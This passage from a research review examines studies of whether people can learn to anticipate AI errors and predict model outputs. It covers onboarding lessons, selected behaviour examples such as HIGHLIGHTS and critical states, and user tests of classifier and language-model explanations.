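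The lessons made no difference on MMLU. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's explanations had already helped, since some indicated that the question could not be answered. They also point to the 20-point gap between GPT-3.5 and people working alone, which left few questions on which people would do better by ignoring the AI. Even people who did not take the lessons had read the human-AI card, so the experiment tested what lessons add to a card, which may already teach people part of what they need.

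### Coverage and error ratio

Stringham and colleagues examined three possible reasons for the result on MMLU: GPT-3.5's errors might not have formed patterns worth teaching, the system might have described the patterns badly, or team accuracy might not have reflected what people learned.

They judge whether a pattern is worth teaching by two measures. Coverage is the share of all the AI's errors that fall in a group of questions, and the error ratio is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones within the group:

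$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{errors in the group}}{\text{all errors}} \qquad \text{error ratio} = \frac{\text{errors in the group}}{\text{right answers in the group}}$$

Suppose an AI makes 200 errors in total, and 40 of them are in a group of 90 questions. The group's coverage is 40/200, or 0.20, and its error ratio, wrong answers divided by right ones, is 40/50, or 0.8. A user who never uses the AI for these questions avoids a fifth of its errors but loses 50 right answers.

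The two measures trade off against each other. "Complex problem solving" might cover most of an AI's errors, but it would also include many questions the AI answers correctly. A very narrow group can have a high error ratio and still account for hardly any errors.

Stringham and colleagues grouped questions by existing labels, such as school subject, and set a threshold of 0.5 for the error ratio, meaning the AI is wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5's errors did follow patterns worth teaching, since it reached this threshold in all five of MMLU's mathematics subjects and in two of the health subjects. Those two together covered 36.7% of its errors in health.

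They also analysed 4,900 school mathematics problems labelled by the skill required. GPT-3.5 had five groups above the threshold, covering 37.6% of its errors, while the stronger GPT-4o had one, covering 11.2%. A user who learned GPT-4o's one weak group perfectly would still have no warning of the other 88.8% of its errors. The researchers excluded one skill with 0% accuracy because it would have skewed the analysis, though a warning about that skill might have been the most useful one for users.

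As AI systems improve, groups with high error ratios become rarer. If a model is wrong on only 10 of 100 questions in its weakest group, the error ratio is 10/90, or 0.11. Users told to avoid the model there would lose nine right answers for every error they avoided, so it would make more sense to advise them to check its answers. Stringham and colleagues accept that lower thresholds may be necessary for very accurate models and where errors can do serious harm, as in medical diagnosis.

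GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are now old, so lists of their weak subjects are no longer reliable. Broader descriptions of failures may stay useful longer. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, sorted failures in chatbot conversations from 2024 into eight types, then replaced the chatbot's replies with replies from three newer models. The newer models failed much less often, but the mix of types seemed stable. In 79% of the original failures, users gave no clear sign that anything had gone wrong, which suggests that people often won't discover such patterns through ordinary use.

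### Finding the patterns automatically

Stringham and colleagues then tested whether automatic methods could find the same patterns they had identified using the labels. A language model scored how well each description matched these patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). For GPT-3.5's errors in MMLU mathematics, Mozannar and colleagues' system scored 2.40, or 3.07 when it also received GPT-3.5's reasoning. The simplest method, which gave GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, scored 4.47.

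One description from Mozannar and colleagues' system referred to "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", while the simpler method's description mentioned field extensions, eigenvectors and cyclic groups. Only the second would help someone recognise a question in abstract algebra. However, the score depends on how well the best description matches each known pattern. Adding false descriptions therefore does not lower the score, even though a user who learned a false pattern would avoid the AI for no reason.

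### Whether people learned to anticipate failures

Poor descriptions could explain why the lessons had no effect on MMLU, but Stringham and colleagues' own experiment suggests that people can learn something even from poor ones. They reused the descriptions that Mozannar and colleagues had generated. Participants saw 20 exam questions and, instead of answering them, said for each one whether they would use the AI, would not use it or were uncertain. They then took lessons on the AI's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again.

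Eighteen of the 20 participants improved. The average scores differed by 0.88 standard deviations (Cohen's d), conventionally a large effect (p = 0.0009). But the results varied greatly by subject.

| Type of question | Accuracy before lessons | Accuracy after lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Sociology | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| No matching description | 0.00 | 0.63 |
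| High school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |

Accuracy fell most on moral scenarios. Participants predicted that the AI would fail on 16 of these questions before the lessons, but on only 3 afterwards. No description mentioned moral scenarios, but one said that the AI tended to succeed on questions related to sociology, and Stringham and colleagues think participants applied it to moral questions too. Similarly, a warning about quantitative calculations may have led people to distrust the AI on machine learning and statistics. Cabrera and colleagues' participants could not make this mistake because they saw each description only where it applied. When people have to decide for themselves where a description applies, it would help to tell them what it excludes as well as what it covers.

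The overall improvement is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, though participants got no feedback during the tests and so could not have memorised the answers. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends, recruited through the researchers' personal network, and they may have tried harder than strangers would. The researchers had first tried crowdworkers, but even after rewriting the instructions, they trusted only two of six to have understood the task.

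A bigger problem is that participants got credit for choosing the option that fitted the lessons, not for predicting whether GPT-3.5 would answer a particular question correctly. A group can pass the threshold for teaching even if the AI gets two-thirds of the group's questions right, so someone could apply every lesson perfectly and still be wrong about many individual answers.

Five of the 20 questions matched no description, so the correct response was "uncertain". Nobody chose it before the lessons, when there were no descriptions to compare a question with. Afterwards, 63% of responses to these five questions were correct. If all questions counted equally, this added about 16 percentage points to the average score. The average gain was 20 points among participants without a graduate-level background in computer science and 11 points among the rest, so the other 15 questions seem to have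 contributed little. Participants got better on some subjects and worse on others, and much of the net gain may have come from learning when to choose "uncertain".

### The dispute over team accuracy

Stringham and colleagues conclude that whether teaching appears to work can depend on the measure used. Their experiment cannot establish this, because it did not measure team accuracy. It also differed from Mozannar and colleagues' experiment in its participants, task and comparison. To isolate the effect of the measure, researchers would have to record both predictions and final answers from the same people.

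Their argument against relying on team accuracy alone is still sound. Mozannar and colleagues' participants got only 52.8% of the MMLU questions right on their own, so many could have learned where GPT-3.5 failed and still not known the right answers.

Such knowledge would be more useful to someone with a second AI to turn to. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI systems answered 81.7% of questions correctly, while people alone answered just over a third correctly. Only 7.7% of the teams' final answers matched neither of the AIs available to the person. A person who knows that one AI is weak on a topic can choose the other's answer without knowing the topic. The researchers recommend showing where an AI has succeeded and failed in each domain during the work, not only in a summary beforehand, but they did not test such a display.

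In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), team accuracy rose without clear evidence that people got better at spotting the AI's errors. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the 46 items the AI had got right. On the 76 items it had got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not significant. Accuracy across all the items rose by about 10 points, with most of the gain coming from items the AI had got right.

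But accurate predictions do not guarantee better decisions either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when feedback showed an AI to be consistently unhelpful, reliance fell to about chance level only among people who were already very confident in their own answer. People who are less sure may learn that an AI is unreliable and still follow it because they have no better source. A description of a weakness would help them more if it also included other places to look for the answer.

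## Experiments that show selected examples of an AI's behaviour

A developer can show users examples of what an AI does and let them find the pattern, instead of describing the AI's weaknesses in words. Users have time for only a few examples, so what they learn depends on which ones they see. In most of these experiments, an algorithm chose the examples based on an assumption about how people generalise.

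### Why the choice matters

A handful of random outputs will often contain no failures. If an AI fails on 5% of cases, ten random examples have a 60% chance of including no failures (0.95¹⁰). Users would need to see 59 examples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and they can learn little from a single failure about where the others are.

People who see only a few outputs can also miss how a language model repeats itself. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked a model many times for a short biography of a made-up historical figure, and it named most of the characters Elara. Someone who reads one biography has no reason to expect the same name in the next. One researcher interviewed for the paper had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts hundreds of times in ChatGPT to look for rare behaviour.

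Showing users only an AI's successes is worse than showing them a random sample, because they will never see a failure, however many examples they see. In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) compare their summaries of an AI's behaviour to the videos that sports scouts make of players. They note that such videos often show only what a player does well, and they wanted their own summaries to include failures.

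### Choosing cases that teach when to use an AI

Two years before the onboarding system that taught written rules, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried to teach people through examples alone. They assume that a person facing a new question recalls similar teaching cases and applies their lessons, and otherwise falls back on habit:

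$$r(z) = \begin{cases}\text{vote}(B(z)) & \text{if } B(z) \text{ is not empty}\\ g_0(z) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad B(z) = \{\,i : K(z, z_i) > \gamma_i\,\}$$

Here $r(z)$ is the decision whether to use the AI on question $z$, and $g_0$ is the person's habit. $K$ measures how similar two questions are, and $\gamma_i$ is how similar a question must be to teaching case $i$ for its lesson to apply. This is a nearest-neighbour learner in which more similar cases count for more when several lessons apply.

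The algorithm uses greedy selection, adding one teaching case at a time. At each step it chooses the case, and the size of the region around it, that would remove the most errors given the lessons already chosen.

Suppose a user always accepts an AI's answers and has time for two teaching cases. A question about a singer would teach the user to answer music questions without the AI, which removes 12 errors. A question about a film score would remove 10, but 8 of those are among the singer's 12. A question about a footballer would remove 6 different errors. The algorithm picks the singer first. The film score would now remove only 2 more errors, so the algorithm picks the footballer next, for a total of 18. Picking the singer and the film score, the two cases with the largest separate gains, would have removed only 14.

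Broad regions have the same drawback as broad descriptions. For example, widening the singer's region to all entertainment might remove 3 more errors but lose 8 correct answers, so the algorithm keeps the narrower region.

Mozannar and colleagues prove that greedy selection achieves at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the error reduction from the best possible set of the same size. The proof requires that the same advice suits every question in a region and that people learn as modelled.

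### What people learned from the cases

To test the method, the researchers had 150 US crowdworkers answer questions about Wikipedia passages. They simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. They had first examined a real model, but its errors fell into only a few small regions.

One group of 50 worked through nine cases chosen by the algorithm. After each case, they saw the right answer, the AI's answer, two contrasting questions and the words typical of the region, and wrote down a lesson. Another 50 saw 18 cases selected with LIME, a method that highlights the words that most influence an AI's output. The last 50 got no teaching.

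Everyone then faced 15 new questions, 7 of which the AI could answer. They could answer each question themselves or press a button to let the AI answer. Only the untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding.

Of the 50 participants taught with the algorithm's cases, 25 wrote down the right lessons about which topics the AI was good or bad at, compared with 14 of 50 in the LIME group. Another 14 of those taught with the algorithm's cases wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, such as "AI is good at people" when the AI was good at musicians, and the remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant. The selection of cases may not explain the gap between the two taught groups, because the LIME group did not see the contrasting questions or the typical words.

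The scores below measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct answer, from 0 to 100.

| Questions | Algorithm's cases, everyone | Algorithm's cases, right lessons | LIME's cases | No teaching, AI's answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 58.2 | 62.8 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Answered by the person | 67.6 | 73.9 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Left to the AI | 50.7 | 53.4 | 48.1 | 57.8 |

Overall, people taught with the algorithm's cases did no better than untaught people, who had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers. Within the taught group, those who wrote the right lessons scored 9 points higher than the rest. They may have been more careful or more able to begin with, so the lessons may not explain the difference.

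Even the people who wrote the right lessons made little use of them, as the bottom row shows. They scored 53.4, although their lessons were on the screen while they worked. Pressing the button at random would have given an average of 46.7. The AI was always right on its good topics, so someone who left only those questions to it would have scored 100 on them. Identifying an AI's weak topics is evidently easier than recognising them in a new question or acting on that knowledge.

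In the experiment with real people, the algorithm also lacked information it needed, because it knew neither their habits nor their abilities. Mozannar and colleagues ran simulations with artificial learners and measured how far accuracy fell short of always choosing whichever of the learner and the AI was more likely to be right. Without teaching, the shortfall was 16.7 percentage points. Teaching cut it to 6.4 when the algorithm knew the learner's habits and abilities, to 6.9 when it knew only the abilities, and to 13.5 when it did not know the abilities.

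### Examples chosen for a single prediction

In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) showed people pictures and asked them to predict which of two labels an image classifier had given each one. One picture showed a barn that the classifier had labelled a flagpole.

The researchers compared 76 people who got no help with 66 who saw four extra pictures, two for each label. An algorithm chose these from the classifier's training data as the most likely to lead a simulated learner to the classifier's actual answer. Maps on the pictures showed which areas had influenced the classifier.

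| Classifier's answer | Correct predictions without help | With examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All cases | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Without help, people mostly predicted that the classifier would give the answer they would give themselves. The examples and maps made them better at predicting its mistakes but worse at predicting its correct answers. They made more correct predictions overall because the test contained twice as many mistakes as correct answers. If the classifier were right 90% of the time and people's success rates on each kind of answer stayed the same, the help would lower the share of correct predictions from 80% to 75%. This kind of help is therefore more useful for finding errors than for predicting the classifier in everyday use.

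The algorithm also needed the classifier's answer to choose the examples, and it chose new examples for each picture. The result therefore does not show that people could predict the classifier's answers on other pictures without this help.

### Revealing what an agent is trying to do

Users of an AI that acts, such as a robot or a game-playing program, need to predict its choices. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, reasoned that people who understand what a robot is trying to achieve can predict its behaviour in situations they have never seen. They simulated a self-driving car whose objective was a weighted sum of features, such as its distance from another car and how sharply it accelerated. The weights, $\theta$, determine how the car trades off safety against speed.

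An observer who sees the car drive in several scenes can update their belief about the weights by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid \xi_1, \ldots, \xi_n) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$$

where $\xi_i$ is the path the car takes in scene $i$. Suppose the car is equally likely to be aggressive or defensive. On an empty road both kinds stay in lane, so an example there teaches nothing. If an aggressive car would cut in front of another car 90% of the time and a defensive one 10%, seeing it cut in raises the probability that it is aggressive from 50% to 90%. The algorithm searches for scenes that move the observer's belief towards the true weights.

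A perfect reasoner would need only one example, because every other set of weights would produce a slightly different path. People cannot see such small differences, so the researchers tried several models of an imprecise observer. In the most successful one, people rule out an objective only if its path would look clearly different from the one they saw.

The researchers tested this on crowdworkers, 161 of whom passed an attention check. After watching the examples, participants picked the car's path from four options in each of six new traffic scenes and rated their confidence. Higher confidence raised their score when they were right and lowered it when they were wrong.

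Examples chosen for the best imprecise observer led to higher scores than the single example chosen for a perfect reasoner (p = 0.025). But these scores were not significantly higher than those of another 28 people who saw eight random examples (p = 0.23). The number of examples was almost uncorrelated with performance (r = 0.03).

Huang and colleagues then noticed that people who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, did worse on scenes where it merged behind than people who had seen it do neither. They seemed to conclude that the car always merged in front. The researchers therefore changed the algorithm to include an example of every strategy the car used, and tested the change on 53 more people. The revised selection did better than random examples, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the researchers had already made several comparisons.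 Random examples that covered every strategy did not do significantly better than ordinary random ones.

The case for the algorithm is therefore weak, but developers can still learn from the pattern in the errors. If they show an AI doing something surprising, they should also show when it does the opposite.

### Showing the moments that matter most

Most of what an agent does is routine, so a long recording can contain little that is worth watching. Amir and Amir's algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, looks for moments when a wrong action would cost the agent dearly. It defines the importance of a state $s$ as

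$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's own estimate of the total reward it will get if it takes action $a$ now. If the agent expects between 280 and 300 points whichever way it turns, the importance is 20. If one direction leads into a ghost and would leave it with only 40, the importance is 260.

Amir and Amir applied the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm to three Ms. Pac-Man agents, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The algorithm picked five clips from 50 simulated games, each showing an important moment and what happened around it. Forty crowdworkers watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose which should play on their behalf, earning 10 cents whenever they picked the better one. Every participant saw three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips and the first clips from a game.

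The odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with the first clips. Someone who would be right 60% of the time with random clips would be right 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. The first clips misled participants when they compared the best agent with the worst, apparently because the best one took more risks early in the game.

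Important moments can resemble each other, so Amir and Amir also built a version in which a new clip can replace only the most similar clip already in the summary. In a second experiment with 48 people, this version helped participants tell the two weakest agents apart but made no significant difference for the other pairs.

These experiments measured which agent people preferred and did not ask anyone to predict a move. The method also depends on the agent's own judgement of what is important, so a poorly trained agent may not recognise a dangerous moment and would then leave it out of its summary. A summary made up of rare emergencies can also make them look common, so Amir and Amir suggest telling viewers how often each situation occurs.

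Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, asked whether seeing an AI's critical states helps people decide when to step in. They compared the best action in a state with the average one, not the worst, and called the state critical if the gap was large. If a self-driving car's critical states don't include a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, a passenger can infer that the car may not stop for one.

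Judging an AI from selected examples requires people to notice what is missing, and they may not. In a preliminary study, 72 people either saw critical states from an imaginary program that played Pong, a simple table-tennis video game, or read that the program won 95% of its games. Seeing a clearly wrong move lowered trust and made people more likely to take control. Leaving out an important moment had no clear effect.

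The main study used two programs that steered a simulated car. One had trained for longer, but they crashed at similar rates, once every 700 and once every 640 time steps, so people could hardly have told them apart by crash rate. Sixty people saw each program in ten critical states, in random states, or in a minute of continuous driving. They then rated how likely they were to take control in various traffic situations.

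Only people who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse program than from the better one (p = 0.001). Their trust ratings did not differ significantly between the programs, so a study that measured only trust would have missed the effect. But the main analysis combined seven critical situations, only some of which were known weaknesses of the worse program, so it shows that people could tell which program was worse but does not show that they knew where it would fail.

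### When the assumed learner is the wrong one

An algorithm that selects examples for one kind of learner may choose badly for another. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways people might learn from examples. An imitator looks for the most similar situation they have seen and expects the same action. A goal-inferrer works out the agent's goal and predicts the action that would achieve it. If an agent moves left onto a blue tile, an imitator expects it to move left again in a similar position, while a goal-inferrer expects it to head for blue tiles wherever they are.

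In simulations, artificial learners usually did worse when the examples didn't match their way of learning. On the questions later used with people, they were right 67% to 100% of the time with examples selected for their way of learning, and 11% to 33% of the time with examples selected for the other way.

The researchers then showed 147 crowdworkers a summary of an agent's behaviour and asked them to predict its action in nine new situations. In one task, the agent chose drugs for a patient based on six blood measurements, with the medical names disguised. In the other, it moved around a grid of coloured tiles. Each participant did one task with one kind of summary.

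| Task | Summary for imitators | Summary for goal-inferrers | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing drugs | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Coloured grid | 38% | 37% | 20% |

On the drug task, 78% of participants described something like imitation when asked how they had made their predictions, and only one described inferring a goal. The summary designed for people who imitate worked better on this task (p < 0.001), as Lage and colleagues expected. But it showed 12 separate situations, while the other summary showed four sequences of three consecutive steps. People may have done better because they saw a wider variety of patients.

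On the grid, the kind of summary made no difference. People who described inferring a goal were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who described imitation. People chose their own strategies, so the gap may partly reflect ability or effort. Still, it suggests that telling people to look for the agent's goal could help more on such a task than changing the examples.

People also noticed features that the algorithms ignored. Some thought the agent on the grid was heading for the centre of the screen, although they had been told that it responded only to colour. A developer could find such mistakes by asking a few users to predict what the AI will do in new cases, and then add examples that rule them out.

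### Recent work on agents and language models

Recent research on summarising agents often tests something other than whether people can predict what an agent will do in new situations. *From Actions to Words* (2025) compares written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS videos by asking people which of three agents a summary describes. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), summaries of how a team of robots divides its work helped people answer questions such as which robot was most likely to do a task. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) comes closer to testing prediction, because participants watched three runs of a scripted agent and the start of another, then predicted the agent's next five moves. The three runs were meant to familiarise people with the game and the agent, so the experiment does not show which runs are most useful for teaching.

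Very few experiments, if any, appear to have shown people selected outputs from a language model and then tested how well they could predict its behaviour on new prompts. Stringham and colleagues tested whether people could anticipate a language model's failures, but they taught people with written descriptions and used the same questions before and after the teaching.

Reif and colleagues showed people many outputs at once in three online studies with 47, 44 and 40 participants. They compared a plain list with a diagram that merges shared phrases into a single path and shows differences as branches. The diagram made it easier to judge which of two sets of outputs was more varied, but the list worked better for finding specific differences between two sets and for understanding a single set. Participants judged outputs in front of them, so the studies do not show whether either format would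 help people predict the answer to a new prompt.

The methods for game-playing agents also do not carry over directly to language models. Huang and colleagues trained their driving programs to act as randomly as possible wherever the choice made little difference, so a strong preference for one action was a sign that the moment mattered. A language model can assign nearly all the probability to a trivial next word such as "of" and spread it across several options for the word that decides whether its answer is right. To select informative examples, a developer would need another measure of importance, such as how much harm a wrong answer would do or how often users predict the model's answer incorrectly.

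## User studies that test whether explanations improve prediction

An explanation is meant to tell users why an AI produced an output, so that they can apply the reason to new cases instead of having to find the pattern from examples. Researchers have tested this by asking people to predict a model's outputs with and without explanations. The explanations have usually improved people's predictions little or not at all. They have often helped much more when AI models made the predictions in place of people, so results for people and AI models should be considered separately.

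### How a simulation test works

Hase and Bansal designed their forward test to separate the effect of explanations from whatever else people learn about a model. It has four steps:

1. Participants study 16 inputs, with the correct answer and the model's output for each.
2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the first 16.
3. They study the first 16 inputs again, this time with an explanation of each output.
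4. They predict the outputs for the same new inputs as in step 2.

The change in accuracy between steps 2 and 4 is the estimated effect of the explanations. Participants never see explanations of the inputs they must predict, because some explanations contain the answer. LIME, for example, gives the probability of the output along with the most influential words. Anyone who saw this beside a test item could predict the output correctly without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal point to three earlier studies that used the same items for explanation and prediction.

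The counterfactual test has no study phase. Participants predict the outputs for altered inputs, then repeat the predictions with an explanation of each original output. The explanations don't cover the altered inputs, so participants still have to work out how each change will affect the output.

Even when explanations are withheld, people can simply give the answer they think is correct instead of predicting the model's output. Using equal numbers of right and wrong outputs in the test addresses this, but it also makes errors far more common than in ordinary use. The scores therefore show whether explanations help, but not how often people would normally predict the model correctly.

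### Explanations of classifiers

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They collected 1,103 responses in the forward test and 1,063 in the counterfactual test. One classifier sorted film reviews, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

Each group saw one kind of explanation. LIME gave weights to words or facts, and Anchor gave a rule, such as that the presence of a certain word made the output very likely. The prototype method showed a similar example from the training data. The decision boundary method changed the input step by step until the output flipped. The composite combined all four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with statistically significant changes in bold. The first two result columns and the last two divide the same responses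 in different ways.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |
| *Accuracy before explanations* | *62.7%* | *70.7%* | *69.7%* | *63.1%* |

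Only LIME on income records and prototypes in the counterfactual test produced clear gains. Even these are uncertain, because with 20 comparisons, about one would reach significance by chance if no explanation had any effect, and each combination of method and data had only about four people on average. The margins of error were around 10 points, so the results don't rule out useful gains from the other methods.

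One test item shows how an explanation can help people predict a classifier's output. The film classifier rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment". LIME had given those two words most of the weight, which suggested that the output would stay positive. Five of the six participants who saw LIME or prototype explanations predicted this correctly, up from three before they saw the explanations.

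For another positive review, Anchor's rule was that "bittersweet" made a positive output very likely. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the output became negative. The rule gave a sufficient condition for a positive output, but not a necessary one, so it did not apply once the word was gone. Only 7 of 13 predictions on this item were correct after participants saw explanations of various kinds.

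Some of the students said they had trouble remembering in step 4 what they had learned in step 3. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) addressed this problem and also gave people much more access to the model. Its 173 crowdworkers predicted whether the model would classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. After each guess, they learned the model's output, then edited the review and watched the model's confidence change. They saw 20 reviews with explanations and 10 without, with one unexplained review after every two explained ones. They averaged 7.5 edits per review, so they saw the model's response to about 225 different texts.

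No explanation reliably improved participants' predictions of the models' outputs. One model was linear, meaning it added up a fixed weight for each word. People who saw these weights highlighted in the text correctly predicted its output 55% of the time, compared with 53% for those who saw no explanations. For a more complex classifier built on BERT, accuracy was 57% without explanations and between 56% and 61% with four kinds of explanation. The groups had about 25 people each, too few to rule out a gain of several points.

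These scores are close to what people could achieve without knowing anything about the model. Earlier research found that people identify fake hotel reviews about 60% of the time, and the BERT classifier was right about 90% of the time. If human and classifier errors are unrelated, a person who predicts the classifier's output by judging the review themselves will be right about 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1).

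Explanations did help some participants with another task, which was to reword reviews to make the model less confident without changing what the reviews said about the stay. These participants had seen lists of the 20 words most strongly associated with each class, taken from a linear model that imitated the BERT classifier. When they later edited reviews without explanations, they reversed the classifier's output 32% of the time, compared with 12% for people who had never seen explanations. A user with such a list might know how to change an output but still be unable to predict it, because it is easier to learn that a word pushes the output towards "fake" than to weigh all the words in a review against each other.

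### Seeing how the whole model works

People can predict a model's output if the model is simple enough and they can see all of it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to work without a model or to see one of four versions. The versions used either two or eight facts about an apartment, and showed either the weight of each fact or only the predicted price. All four predicted the same prices for the apartments in the experiment.

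After 10 practice apartments, participants saw 12 new ones. For each, they predicted the model's price, saw that price, and then estimated what the apartment had sold for. People who saw the weights of the two-fact model predicted its prices best. In an unplanned analysis, people who saw all eight weights did worst.

Unlike Hase and Bansal's participants, these people could see the model while they predicted its output. They could get close by working through its short formula, so the test doesn't show that they had learned how the model behaves.

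Better predictions also did not lead people to use the model better. On ordinary apartments, the model's estimates were more accurate than people's own, so following it more closely would have helped. But people who saw the simple, visible model followed it no more closely than those who saw the complex, hidden one. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's prices for them were far too high. People who could see the weights were less likely to correct these errors than people who saw only the price.

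The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layouts. In their last experiment, they also showed some participants a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual. The note helped where showing the full model had not, and with it, the difference between visible and hidden models essentially disappeared.

### Language models that explain themselves

The explanations in these older studies were weights, rules and examples that people had to interpret. Language models explain their answers in ordinary prose, which is easier to read but may not reflect how the model will answer other questions. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether dolphins swim, and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A user would infer that it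 also answers "yes" for starfish. If it answers "no", its explanation has given the user a false expectation, but checking its answers for accuracy would not reveal the problem because both are correct.

In January 2026, Hong and Roth asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no follow-up questions, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

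Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time. But if people's confidence matched their accuracy at first, they must have been overconfident after reading the explanations.

The kind of follow-up question affected accuracy much more than the explanation did. Without explanations, people were right 82% of the time when the follow-up only changed a quantifier, such as "all" to "some", but 36% of the time, worse than guessing, when the follow-up overturned an assumption behind the original question. Explanations changed accuracy by at most 6 percentage points for any kind of follow-up. A researcher could therefore find high or low accuracy for the same model by choosing different questions.

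Participants' written reasons suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. For example, GPT-4 mentioned a programme that gives free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and a participant used this to predict GPT-4's answer about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations contained persuasive but irrelevant details. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

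Steyvers and colleagues found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy when they varied the length of explanations. People who read longer explanations were more confident that the AI's answer was correct, even though the answers were no more accurate.

Changing how the explanations expressed uncertainty helped. Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that began with wording of low, medium or high confidence. When this wording matched the model's internal probability that its answer was correct, people's confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both improvements depend on the model's internal probabilities being informative. They are improvements in judging whether an answer is correct, not in predicting what the model will answer next.

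Limpijankit and colleagues extended the research from yes-or-no questions to longer texts, where nobody can predict the exact output. They broke GPT-4 Turbo's explanations into separate points and checked how many appeared in its output for a new input to which the explanation applied. Between 81% and 89% of the points appeared in news summaries, depending on when the model gave its explanation, but only 51% to 59% appeared in medical advice. A small change to a medical question can call for different advice. If someone with chest pain during exercise mentions a new caffeine supplement, for instance, the model may tell them to stop taking it instead of recommending a longer warm-up.

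The high score for summaries does not show that explanations helped anyone. The explanations contained general points that most readers would expect anyway, such as that a summary should include the key event. The study had no comparison without explanations. Its human participants, six students, checked whether each point appeared in the new input and in the output, but did not predict anything.

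### AI models as stand-ins for people

Human studies are slow and expensive, so many researchers now have AI models make the predictions. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, trained small models to predict a classifier's output from the same information that people would see. If a trained model cannot use an explanation to predict the output, the explanation probably contains little useful information, but people may still fail to notice or use information that a model can. The researchers found that large differences between explanations in these simulations matched differences in human studies, including Hase and Bansal's. They recommend the method for choosing which explanations to test on people, not for replacing those tests.

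Language models can agree well with people when checking a text. In Limpijankit and colleagues' study, GPT-4 Turbo and students checked the same points. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For news summaries, average agreement was 0.61 between GPT-4 Turbo and a student, and 0.54 between two students. For medical advice, the figures were 0.65 and 0.74.

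Agreement is much weaker when the task is to predict. An AI judge made the same yes-or-no prediction as Hong and Roth's volunteers about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Explanations also helped the AI judges far more than they helped people. Across three explained models, average accuracy rose by about 15 points for the stronger judge and 31 for the weaker one, compared with 2 points for people, who saw only GPT-4's explanations. The judges could decline to predict if they lacked information, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often. Even so, someone who saw only the AI results would greatly overestimate how much the explanations helped people.

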